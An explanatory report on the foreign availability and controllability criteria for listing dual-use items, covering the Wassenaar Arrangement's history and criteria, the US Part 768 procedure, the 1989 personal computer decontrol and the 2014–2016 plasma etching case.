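# Foreign availability and controllability as criteria for listing dual-use items

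## What the Wassenaar criteria say and where they come from

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get the government's permission, called an export licence, before sending certain things abroad. Governments publish control lists, which are technical catalogues of the goods, software and technology that need a licence. One part of a list covers weapons, and the rest covers dual-use items, which are civil products that also have military uses, such as lasers, infrared cameras, machine tools and computers. Listed items can still be exported. The exporter applies for a licence, and officials look at the buyer and the intended use before approving or refusing it. For some trade, they issue one general licence that covers many shipments.

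A licence requirement costs exporters time and sales, and it does little for security if the buyer can go elsewhere or if the item crosses borders unseen. Governments therefore ask two practical questions before they list something. One is about foreign availability: can buyers get a comparable item from sources the control does not reach, in amounts that defeat it? The other is about controllability, meaning how far a government can in practice stop or track the item's transfer. Both appear in a short set of selection criteria that belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items. (United States law has a more detailed, four-part test of its own.)

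Both questions now arise for artificial intelligence, which has its own terms. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP); a very large model may take 10^26 FLOP or more. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability.

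### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar grew out of a Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies ran CoCom from 1950, out of an annex to the US embassy in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It aimed to keep weapons and strategic technology from the Soviet Union, the other Warsaw Pact states, China and a few other communist countries.

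Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis that draws on interviews with the officials who negotiated the lists, describes how strict the controls were under CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor. Members had to deny exports of listed items to the target countries, and a member that wanted an exception needed the consent of all the others. The United States alone asked for 1,150 exceptions in 1982 and 3,790 in 1985. Members quarrelled most about what belonged on the lists. The United States wanted longer lists, while its allies wanted short ones that would be easier to enforce and restrict less trade. In 1990 and 1991 the members rebuilt their list of industrial items and agreed to remove the licence requirement when in doubt about an item, instead of keeping it controlled as before.

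CoCom lost its target when the Cold War ended. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins, the 17 members agreed on 16 November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The members kept using its lists while they negotiated a successor under the working title "New Forum". The first version of the selection criteria dates from those talks, in 1994. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. The participants reached agreement in the Dutch town of Wassenaar on 19 December 1995, and 33 founding members settled the basic document in July 1996.

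The criteria did little to shape the first list. A former British official told Evans that negotiators spent weeks in Paris going through each item, until orders to settle came from their capitals three days before the end. The United States and Britain then dropped their objections and accepted what was there, including "a lot of controls on the table which were meaningless and out-dated". This is one person's memory from more than a decade later. Still, the criteria had existed for over a year when the negotiators settled, and did not keep those entries off the list.

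The new body was also much weaker than the old one. Its founding document names no enemy. Members cannot block one another's exports, and RFE/RL (1996) reported that the group only expected them to report such exports voluntarily. Each government issues or refuses licences under its own law. Russia, France and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a "reference list" that does not bind their controls, although Evans notes that their national controls reflect it and often go further.

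### The wording, and how much it binds

The criteria take up less than a page in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). Members adopted them in 1994 and amended them in 2004 and 2005. The first condition concerns military value and limits control to items that are "major or key elements" of the "indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities". Footnotes define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and "military capabilities" as whatever the separate Munitions List controls. Under this wording, a product that is merely useful to an army does not clearly qualify.

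Items that pass this condition "should also be evaluated" against four criteria:

- "Foreign availability outside Participating States." Participating States are the members, so the criterion concerns supply from countries that have not joined.
- "The ability to control effectively the export of the goods." This is controllability.
- "The ability to make a clear and objective specification of the item." An exporter or a customs officer has to be able to tell whether an entry covers the product in front of them.
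- "Controlled by another regime." Separate groups of states keep lists for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. An item on one of those lists should not normally go on Wassenaar's too, unless Wassenaar's purposes require extra coverage or the two groups' concerns differ.

The military condition defines what belongs on the list. Governments weigh the four criteria beneath it, but none of them alone prevents a listing, so an item can be listed even if it is on sale elsewhere. The criteria don't specify how many foreign suppliers there must be, how good the foreign product must be, or how much leakage is tolerable. The criterion on other regimes comes closest to prohibiting a listing, but it includes the word "normally" and has two exceptions.

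In practice, the criteria are stricter than their wording, at least for whoever makes the proposal. According to Evans, a government that wants to tighten controls has to justify how the item meets all the criteria, while one that wants to relax them need only show that an item now fails one. The other members decide by consensus whether the case succeeds, with no independent referee. They can therefore all accept a listing despite foreign suppliers, and one determined government can keep an item on the list after it has failed every criterion, even though the requirements for proposals seem to favour shorter lists.

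Foreign availability depends on who else sells the item, while controllability depends on the item's size, how many exist and how it travels. The two are easy to confuse because a control will not work if an item fails either criterion. The cases in this table are illustrations.

| Item | Available outside the members? | Can members control its export? | What a licence requirement achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
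| A 20-tonne machine tool that a Chinese firm also makes | Yes | Yes | Members stop their own sales, and the buyer orders from China |
| Unpublished know-how held by a few engineers at one firm | No | Hardly | Buyers have no other source, but the know-how can leave in an email or a conversation |
| A program free to download from servers in many countries | Yes | No | Next to nothing |
| A bus-sized machine that one firm in a member state builds, a few dozen a year | No | Yes | Members can deny it to a buyer until a rival maker appears |

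The remedies also differ. For the machine tool, members would have to persuade China to adopt the same control. That would not protect the know-how, which needs better security at the firm. The wording of the controllability criterion fits the machine tool much better than the know-how because it refers to "goods", although the opening sentence of the criteria also covers technologies.

Some listed items also appear on a shorter Sensitive List, and a few of those on a Very Sensitive List. For the Sensitive List, an item must be a key element directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities, and its spread must significantly undermine the Arrangement's objectives. A note adds a rule that the ordinary list lacks: "General commercially applied materials or components should not be included." Materials and components in wide commercial use can therefore still be placed on the ordinary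 list. A footnote also leaves members free to treat an item as sensitive in special circumstances. For exporters, the tiers affect the licensing procedure more than whether an export is allowed. Under the members' non-binding guidelines, general licences are acceptable for ordinary and Sensitive items, while Very Sensitive items require case-by-case decisions. The US Commerce Department's *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* explains that some Sensitive items can be exported under a licence exception, but that the United States has promised to share what it can about shipments of such items to non-members.

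### How a proposal becomes a listing

A listing starts when one government fills in a form with thirteen sections, including "Foreign Availability" and "Controllability". Evans reprints a 2007 form, with the country's name blacked out, that proposed tighter controls on fibre lasers with a very narrow bandwidth. The existing entry covered efficient continuous lasers of this general type only above 100 watts, and the proposal would have lowered the limit to 5 watts for the narrow-bandwidth ones. The military concern was that these lasers were small and light and could run on batteries, so someone could build them into a portable weapon that dazzles people and is hazardous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or even kilometres.

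Under "Foreign Availability", the government wrote that the lasers were currently available only in the USA. Under "Controllability", it wrote that they had come on the market in October 2006, so numbers were unknown. It gave no other evidence on either point. The availability entry answers the question, since the United States is a member, but the controllability entry hardly does. Evans reads it as a claim that the state could probably control the lasers. The reasoning was most likely that makers had sold few of them so far. This is only one form, but it suggests that one sentence could be enough to address a criterion.

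The rest of the procedure takes most of a year. Governments usually circulate their proposals in early March. The Experts Group, made up of technical specialists from the members, then meets for two weeks, sets up working groups for the proposals that need them and polls every delegation. Governments bargain informally over the summer, and the experts meet for another two weeks in the autumn. Whatever they agree goes to the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually in December. Governments made about 60 proposals in an average year when Evans did his research. An unwritten rule allowed a proposal to remain under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor had to withdraw and rework it.

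Much of the bargaining is over numbers, because entries on the dual-use list describe measurable features such as power or wavelength. The drafting guidelines discourage entries that treat the same item differently according to its use. Members write entries this way to try to meet the criterion of a clear specification, but entries based on measurable features soon become outdated when performance improves.

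Nothing changes for exporters until their own country amends its law. The United States places Wassenaar's dual-use items on its Commerce Control List, and in the European Union the European Commission amends an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation. The decisions of the December 2025 Plenary took almost a year to take effect in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the Commission had updated the EU list to match them. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a customer notice from the trade-software company AEB. A government that proposed a threshold in early 2025 therefore had to guess what would be on the market some twenty months later.

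Delay makes it hard to decide when to propose a control. A former British official told Evans that this was often the most difficult decision. A government that moves too early restricts what is still academic research, but if it waits, the knowledge may enter the public domain, at which point "you can't control it anymore". On this account, an item can stop being controllable, sometimes before the first meeting about it.

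### Membership, and consensus since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. India was the last to join, after a decision in December 2017. China, Belarus and Israel are not members, and the Arms Control Association counts all three among the major arms exporters missing from the Arrangement. Israel still applies the Arrangement's control lists.

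The criteria count an item as foreign only if it is available "outside Participating States", so a sensor on sale in China qualifies but one sold only in Russia, which is a member, does not. This made sense while Russia cooperated in restricting exports. It has made less sense since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which the European Commission excluded Russia from the EU's general export authorisations.

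Consensus gives each member a veto over changes to the lists, so a blocked proposal may well have met every selection criterion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Wassenaar Arrangement*, says that the Arrangement, unlike CoCom, has no veto over list revisions. This is true of licensing, which each member decides for itself, but it cannot be right about the common lists. Since 2022 Russia has frequently vetoed proposed controls on technologies that matter to its military, according to the 2026 issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*. The brief also mentions proposals for a "Wassenaar minus one", a regime without the obstructive member.

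Members have continued to change the lists, however. NTI records new controls in 2022 on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion, and in 2023 on high-performance electronic equipment. At the Plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems. The chair said they were removed because they no longer have military significance, which means they failed the opening condition. In that statement, the chair did not mention foreign availability or controllability. The next Plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

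The consensus rule has blocked a set of additions to the Wassenaar list, and many members have adopted those controls on their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in its 2026 yearbook that more and more governments, as well as the EU, now control the blocked items under their own laws because of Russia's veto. In the EU, the idea dates from a Commission white paper of January 2024. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the Commission wanted a way to list items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. A memorandum by the European Commission (2025) sets out the legal basis, which is that the commitments EU countries have made as Wassenaar members can justify listing an item even if it has not been added to the Wassenaar list. The University of Liège (2025) noted that the 2025 update of the EU list contained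 such items.

The 2026 update did so again. Its new entries include equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, single-wafer cleaning machines and some advanced computing chips. The Plenary chair's summary of the 2025 changes mentions none of these, which suggests that they came by the new route. For such items, the membership list no longer shows where the control applies. A buyer who cannot get a licence in Germany may find a seller in a member state that has not adopted the extra control, and under the criteria as worded, that seller would not count as foreign availability.

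## How the United States tests for foreign availability

The Wassenaar criterion on foreign availability is five words long, and members decide for themselves how much foreign supply is enough. The United States has a much more detailed test, with definitions and deadlines, and exporters have a right to start it. According to *Export Controls* (1988), a General Accounting Office audit, the idea entered US law in 1977, when Congress told the president not to control products that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required it.

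Section 5(f) of the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as amended in 1985 and 1988, required the Secretary of Commerce to keep reviewing whether controlled items were available abroad. Once the Secretary found that an item was available, the Commerce Department could not require a licence for it while the foreign supply lasted, unless the president decided that dropping the control would harm national security.

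The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, sets out the detailed procedure in *Part 768* of the Export Administration Regulations. Part 768 applies only to national security controls. The department also controls some items for foreign policy reasons, and those controls can stay in place regardless of an assessment's result. Encryption items that moved from the military list in 1996 are exempt from mandatory review.

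### Who can ask, and for what

Any company or trade association can file a foreign availability submission, a written claim with evidence attached. A technical advisory committee, a panel of industry and government specialists on one group of products, can certify that an item in its field is available abroad. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a claim.

Part 768 separates "controlled countries", mostly the communist states of the Cold War and their successors, from all others. Exporters can claim that an item is available to countries in either group, but committees can certify availability only to controlled countries.

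An exporter whose licence application BIS has refused, or is about to refuse, can ask for a denied licence assessment within 90 days of the refusal. The evidence must concern that sale. If the exporter succeeds, the Secretary approves the licence for the items, countries and quantities on the application, but other exporters still need a licence. The Secretary must refuse a sale that would itself make the control ineffective, which prevents exporters from weakening a control through successive sales.

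A decontrol assessment has wider consequences because it can remove the licence requirement for all exporters. Anyone can request one at any time, even if they haven't been refused a licence. After granting a claim over a denied licence, the Secretary must also consider whether the same evidence justifies a decontrol assessment.

A lighter procedure applies to sales to countries outside the controlled group. The foreign item must be of "similar" quality, a slightly looser standard than "comparable", and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS must then process licence applications for that item within a fixed time, or the exporter may treat the licence as approved. The supplement to Part 768 for listing qualifying items is blank.

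### The four elements

BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the item meets all four elements of the test.

| Element | Meaning in Part 768 | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, contracts, shipping documents, advertisements in the country's media |
| From a non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | A component list with the origin of each part, or a report that the maker has no ties to a US company |
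| In sufficient quantity | There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective | Serial production, spare factory capacity, foreign stocks, market studies |
| Of comparable quality | It has the characteristics specified on the control list and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life | A sample, manuals, an independent comparison, proof that the two products are interchangeable |

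The first element covers more suppliers than the Wassenaar criterion, which counts only supply from outside the membership. Under the 1979 Act, products from US allies also counted if the ally did not restrict their export to controlled countries or did not restrict it effectively. Under the Act, an item's presence on an ally's control list was not enough to prove effective control. The Bureau of Industry and Security is more cautious in its current guidance. It suggests the procedure to exporters who face competition from countries outside Wassenaar, and explains that an item does not ordinarily count as available if a member of a control regime exports it under licence.

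Quantity is the hardest element to judge because it depends on the meaning of "ineffective". For a controlled country, a control is ineffective when keeping it would not restrict the supply of items that would contribute significantly to that country's military potential. BIS must therefore compare the foreign supply with the needs of the country's armed forces, which may be far smaller than those of its civilian market. If an army needs 200 special cameras, civilian buyers want 50,000, and a foreign firm can deliver 300, the foreign supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective under this definition.

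An exporter is unlikely to know how many cameras a foreign army needs. Part 768 partly allows for this by accepting indirect evidence, such as civilian use of the product abroad or signs that the country is not trying to buy it in the West. BIS also asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies to analyze military needs, so it may reject the exporter's claim because of a figure the exporter never sees.

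Quality can also be disputed. Part 768's list of factors includes "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control, and the 1979 Act let the Secretary consider cost, reliability and the supply of spare parts. A foreign machine with the right specifications can fail the test if it often breaks down and cannot be repaired.

The Act favoured the exporter on disputed facts. The Secretary had to accept an applicant's written statements if "reasonable" evidence supported them, unless "reliable" evidence, such as a physical test, an expert opinion or intelligence, contradicted them. Part 768 defines reasonable evidence as relevant and credible, and requires reliable evidence to be dependable as well. An exporter could therefore succeed with catalogues and trade articles if the government had no reliable evidence to the contrary.

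### From claim to decision

BIS first checks whether a submission contains enough evidence that foreign availability may exist. If it does, BIS opens an assessment, announces it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and asks other agencies for information. BIS then recommends a finding to the Secretary, who makes the decision. When an exporter makes the claim, the Secretary must decide within four months and publish the outcome within five. A committee's certification requires an answer within 90 days, and assessments the Secretary starts have no deadline.

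The deadlines for exporters' claims used to be stricter. Under the 1979 Act, the four months ran from the day the department received the claim. If the department did not publish an answer on time, it could no longer require a licence for the item. Under Part 768, the period begins only when BIS accepts that the evidence is sufficient, so BIS can keep asking for more evidence before any deadline applies. BIS also faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

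A positive finding leads to decontrol unless the president intervenes. For items that the allies controlled jointly, the United States first had to submit the change to CoCom, which had up to four months to review it. An exporter can appeal a negative finding, and BIS can reopen any finding if foreign supply appears or disappears.

### The national security override

Under the national security override, the president can keep a control despite foreign availability by deciding that its absence would harm national security. After an exporter claims foreign availability, the head of any agency may recommend an override, and the Commerce Department must publish the president's decision with a short statement of reasons and an estimate of the economic cost. Exporters cannot appeal the decision.

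An override lasts six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply. The president can extend it by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. When the talks end, BIS may keep the control only to the extent that the talks have eliminated the supply. If they have failed, BIS must decontrol the item for the destinations in the assessment. If a supplying country agrees to cooperate, US firms no longer need a licence to sell the item there, which gives that country a reason to agree.

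This procedure assumes that diplomacy can remove the foreign supply. That is plausible when the supplier is a friendly country that might adopt the same control, but it makes little sense when the buyer makes the item itself, which also counts as available-in-fact. For a product made in China, the United States would have to persuade China to stop supplying itself, and under Part 768 the control would end after 18 months at the latest.

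### Why weaker items go free as well

When the Secretary decontrols an item because of foreign availability, similar items also lose their licence requirement if their function, technological approach and performance do not exceed those of the assessed item. Without this rule, an exporter could sell a fast computer without a licence but would need one for a slower model. Companies would also have to prove foreign availability again for each product.

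The reasoning is that a buyer who can get the better item abroad does not need the weaker one. This is usually true, but a foreign maker might be able to supply a few hundred advanced machines, enough for the military purpose in question, and not the many thousands of simpler ones that an army could use for something else. Part 768 does not require a separate count for the simpler machines, so one successful claim can remove controls on a whole range of products.

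### A regulation that has outlived its statute

Part 768 still cites sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the 1979 Act as its legal basis. When that Act lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep the export regulations in force, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2016) explains. Congress replaced most of the Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The legal database Counsel Stack dates the repeal of section 5 to 13 August 2018.

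Part 768 survived because of a transition clause in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter (2019), under which rules in force when the law was enacted continue until the government changes or revokes them. It was still in force on 8 June 2026, according to *Foreign availability assessment* (1996) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The text of Part 768 is badly out of date. Its list of 25 controlled countries omits Iran but includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. If an exporter filed a claim about Estonia today, BIS would have to compare foreign supply with the needs of the Estonian army. Part 768 also directs the State Department to send decontrol proposals to the "former COCOM regime" for review, although CoCom closed in 1994. BIS's guidance mentions negotiations with Wassenaar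 instead.

The 2018 Act requires much less than the old one. It requires the Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items are available in quantities that make a US control ineffective, "including a mechanism to address that disparity". Congress did not specify the mechanism, which could be decontrol or talks with the supplier. The Act contains no deadline for a finding, no duty to decontrol and no time limit on keeping a control despite foreign supply. Such rules now exist only in Part 768, which BIS can rewrite. The Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a company would struggle to enforce even those rules in court.

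The new provision is broader in one respect, because it refers to any item controlled under the Act, whereas Part 768 covers only national security controls. BIS has not extended the procedure to match. The Act's statement of policy says that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective" and should be limited, but it does not prohibit them.

### Section 1758 and emerging technologies

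Section 1758 of the 2018 Act concerns technologies that may need a new control. It requires a standing process, led by the president, in which agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The public must have a chance to comment. Under the United States Code, the agencies have to take three factors into account:

- the development of these technologies in foreign countries;
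- the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States;
- the effectiveness of the controls in limiting their spread to foreign countries.

The factor on foreign development is looser than foreign availability because a working prototype in a foreign laboratory is relevant even if nobody can buy one yet. This suits young technologies, which have no catalogues or sales figures, but leaves more to guesswork. The statute sets no threshold for how far along the foreign laboratory must be before a US control is pointless, and officials can acknowledge strong foreign competition and impose the control anyway.

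The factor on effectiveness covers controllability, which Part 768 leaves out. If an American company were the only maker of an item, the item would fail Part 768's test for foreign availability and stay controlled, even if it leaked easily from that company.

Officials also consider how a control would affect development in the United States, which neither the Wassenaar criteria nor the four elements include. They can therefore reject a control that would work abroad but damage the industry at home.

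After identifying a technology, the government must, with some exceptions, require at least a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must also propose the technology to the relevant international regimes. If a regime has not listed it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control. Under the far stricter 1979 Act, such unilateral controls expired after six months unless the Secretary had found no foreign availability or the president was negotiating for other countries to join. Negotiations could extend a control by at most two further six-month periods. Since Russia began blocking proposals at Wassenaar, a good proposal can easily go three years without agreement, and the 2018 Act allows the American control to continue.

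### What the procedure produced in the 1980s

The Commerce Department formally began its foreign availability programme in 1983. By July 1987 it had started 35 assessments and completed nine, according to GAO. Only two of the nine led to decontrol because of foreign availability. They concerned automatic wafer saws, which cut silicon wafers into chips, and a type of infrared laser detector. In three other cases, including floppy disks, the department decided that the existing rules did not require a licence. In the remaining four, including Winchester disk drives and aerial film, it found no foreign availability.

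The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months, although Commerce had set itself a standard of 90 days for exporters' claims and the law set the same limit for committee certifications. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months. GAO blamed the delays on the difficulty of getting information about foreign products and on Commerce's reluctance to publish findings that the Defense Department opposed. Defense often disputed draft findings in favour of foreign availability but had never opposed a draft finding against it. The two departments also disagreed about how to share evidence, with Commerce inviting Defense officials to read the files at its offices and Defense wanting photocopies.

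Commerce appears to have been reluctant to overrule Defense, judging by the timing of its decisions, though it denied this and some cases were also slow when the departments agreed. In 1987 Defense asked for a national security override in four cases. President Reagan declined in at least three, on jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (which attach fine wires to chips) and 16-bit microcomputers. The White House told Commerce in June to start decontrol, but the finding on jig grinders did not appear until December because the agencies were still arguing over whether the foreign supply existed.

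These numbers cover only the early years and understate the work under way. Between September 1987 and January 1988, Commerce removed at least some controls on ship propellers, wire bonders, jig grinders and a chemical. However, GAO's testimony *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) reported that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products as intended. Congress responded in 1988 by adding the deadlines and the automatic loss of the licence requirement. It also made clear that the Secretary of Commerce did not need another department's agreement to make a finding.

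### The personal computer decision of 1989

Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher used that authority on 18 July 1989, when he announced the decontrol of desktop computers in the class of the IBM AT, then an ordinary office machine. The United States would stop requiring licences for sales to non-communist countries and would ask CoCom to free sales to the Soviet bloc. The Defense Department had argued against decontrol throughout an 18-month review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989), a formal change of policy would have needed the Pentagon's approval, but a finding of foreign availability did not.

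The evidence of foreign supply was strong. *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, in Physics Today, reports that Mosbacher cited 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom. The Soviet bloc already had machines from Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, and factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling similar ones. No other CoCom member still objected to the sales. Mosbacher argued that dropping futile restrictions would strengthen the rest of the control system.

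Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected the next day, saying that the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Current and former Pentagon officials added that the Soviet military could link many such computers into networks for research and logistics. If Cheney was right, the control was still keeping those capabilities from the Soviet bloc and did not meet the legal definition of ineffective.

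Both men could have been partly right. Mosbacher published figures on the number of countries and sellers, but the law also required enough machines to meet Soviet military needs. A few thousand Taiwanese or Hungarian computers would have shown that the product was available, but not that there were enough for large networks. However, personal computers were a mass-market product, and their many competing makers could have expanded production if Soviet buyers had wanted more. Mosbacher's case seems stronger, and President Bush supported him.

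The final order of 15 August decontrolled more computers than the announcement had. Lachica (1989), in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*, reported that some European governments had pressed for a much wider decontrol in CoCom's review. The compromise added laptops, which the Pentagon had kept out in July, and the more capable IBM PS/2 Model 50. It kept controls on certain graphics workstations, even ones no more powerful than the decontrolled desktops. The order also required exporters to ship complete systems, so that buyers could not order components for other uses.

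Computers continued to exceed the limits. Later, but before CoCom closed, the head of Commerce's Office of Foreign Availability announced an increase in the licensing threshold from 12.5 to 67 million theoretical operations per second, Tech Monitor reported. The United States again left the former communist states for CoCom to consider, but was bound to act alone if the allies had not agreed within four months.

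### Hardly any use since

The procedure is now almost never used. A U.S. Senate bill from around 2000 would have greatly strengthened it by letting exporters ship any item with foreign availability or mass-market status to nearly every destination without a license, but Congress did not enact it. In 2016 BIS referred to the "small number of claims received" and considered an electronic filing system not worth the cost.

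The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that one claim takes 255 hours of work, with 105 for the exporter and 15 for each of ten other people who supply information. It expected two claims a year. BIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May 2026 notice to keep the procedure open, contains the same estimates. The figures look carried over from one renewal to the next, so they are poor evidence that two companies a year actually file.

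The guidance page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists only one assessment, of plasma etching equipment for chipmaking, which BIS opened in September 2014 and decided in February 2015. The agency's newer page, *Foreign Availability Assessments*, mentions no later one. BIS has to announce every assessment in the Federal Register, so a later one would be hard to miss. Companies may still have filed unpublished claims since then, because BIS returns claims that have too little evidence and does not have to publish them.

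## What follows a finding, shown by plasma etching machines

The only assessment on BIS's guidance page followed a claim about plasma etching machines that SEMI, a trade association of companies that supply chip factories, filed on 16 July 2014. SEMI argued that China was already making machines as good as the ones US firms needed a licence to sell there. BIS agreed, and had removed the national security control by September 2016. Seven years later, BIS used the same paragraph of the US list, 3B001.c, to control different etching machines.

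### The machines and the old entry

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine then cuts the pattern into the material underneath. In plasma dry etching, an electric field breaks up a gas into charged and highly reactive particles, which do the cutting. "Anisotropic" etching cuts mostly downwards. A liquid acid usually eats sideways as well, which ruins very narrow lines.

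According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the entry covered anisotropic machines that met two conditions. They had to be designed or optimised for critical dimensions (roughly, the narrowest features on the chip) of 65 nanometres or less. They also had to etch evenly, with a non-uniformity of 10% or less at three standard deviations, measured across the wafer but leaving out at most the outer 2 millimetres. For example, if a machine is meant to cut trenches 100 nm deep, the standard deviation of their depths must be no more than about 3.3 nm, so that nearly all of them are between 90 and 110 nm. Evenness matters because one wafer holds many chips, and a machine that is accurate only in the middle wastes the chips elsewhere.

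Governments had described these machines differently before. A British list of 1994, *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, covered etchers that had certain features and also moved wafers from one cassette to another through load-locks, small airlocks that preserve the vacuum.

### The assessment

SEMI filed its claim after years of discussion with officials, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015). The claim led to the first such assessment in more than 20 years. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, was among the companies that helped support the claim, which was odd for a competitor. It may have wanted the US government to confirm that Chinese machines were comparable, or easier access to American technology, but both explanations are guesses.

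BIS announced the assessment on 8 September 2014 and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of Chinese models and their makers, figures on production and exports, any test results, and estimates of what the control was costing US companies. Officials then met with other agencies and took evidence from exporters. In China, they visited a company whose machines met the entry's parameters and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) that was using a Chinese etching tool.

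The determination, published in the Federal Register (2015) on 9 February 2015, found that the machines met all four elements of the legal test. Two of these were easy to show, because the machines were available in China and the supplier was Chinese. On quality, officials had seen a producer whose machines met the US parameters and a foundry that relied on a Chinese tool. The evidence on quantity is the hardest to judge. BIS published no production figures or estimate of how many machines China's military suppliers needed, and a visit to one foundry can't show how many a maker could deliver. BIS may have had good figures it didn't publish, since it allowed companies to submit confidential data.

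The whole process took about seven months from SEMI's claim, less than half the average in the 1980s.

### From the finding to decontrol

US firms still needed a licence after the finding because the entry came from the Wassenaar list, and the United States has committed to controlling everything on that list. BIS therefore gave the State Department a proposal to take to Wassenaar, asking members to delete the entry.

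SEMI also wanted a licence exception in the meantime, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) granted one on 21 May 2015 by making the machines eligible for License Exception CIV. That exception let exporters ship certain items to most civil buyers in countries of national security concern, including China, without asking BIS first. BIS wrote in its explanation that the machines "no longer warrant CIV eligibility", although it was making them eligible.

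The exception also covered software and technology for developing and producing the machines. BIS justified this with the same finding, although the evidence is weaker for software and technology than for the machines. If a Chinese machine is on sale, buyers can get one without going to an American firm, but its maker may still lack much of what American engineers know about building one.

Wassenaar's members agreed to the proposal within the year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015), dated 3 December 2015, records the result as "3.B.1.c. - deleted". The United States followed on 20 September 2016 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016). The machines lost their eligibility for CIV on the same day because the national security control had ended and they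 no longer needed an exception. They stayed on the US list under an anti-terrorism control, which generally did not require a licence for China. CIV lasted until 29 June 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) explains that the agency abolished it for all items because some countries were merging civil and military technology, and exporters could no longer easily tell a civil buyer from a military one.

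The members removed more than the finding clearly supported. The entry's limit of "65 nm or less" had no lower end, so deleting it also released machines for much finer work, whether or not China made anything like them. The members could have lowered the limit instead. A year earlier, they had changed a limit in the entry on lithography machines from 95 nm to 45 nm, which released older machines and kept newer ones under control. BIS's own rules also extend a finding only to similar items that do not outperform the one assessed.

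### How etching controls came back

At first, the new restrictions depended on the buyer. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States put SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, on a list of restricted companies in December 2020. The listing barred SMIC from buying items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below.

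In October 2022 the United States extended this approach to a whole class of factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a list entry for certain chipmaking machines and a separate control on equipment for advanced factories. The list entry was for deposition machines, which add material to the wafer, so it was the control on factories that affected etching. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the thresholds. A US firm now needed a licence to supply a Chinese factory that made any of the following:

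- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below with non-planar transistors, which rise above the wafer's surface;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would normally refuse a licence if the factory was Chinese-owned and would decide case by case if a multinational owned it. BIS said the matter was too urgent for the Section 1758 procedure, so it added the new equipment entry without that procedure's review of foreign development.

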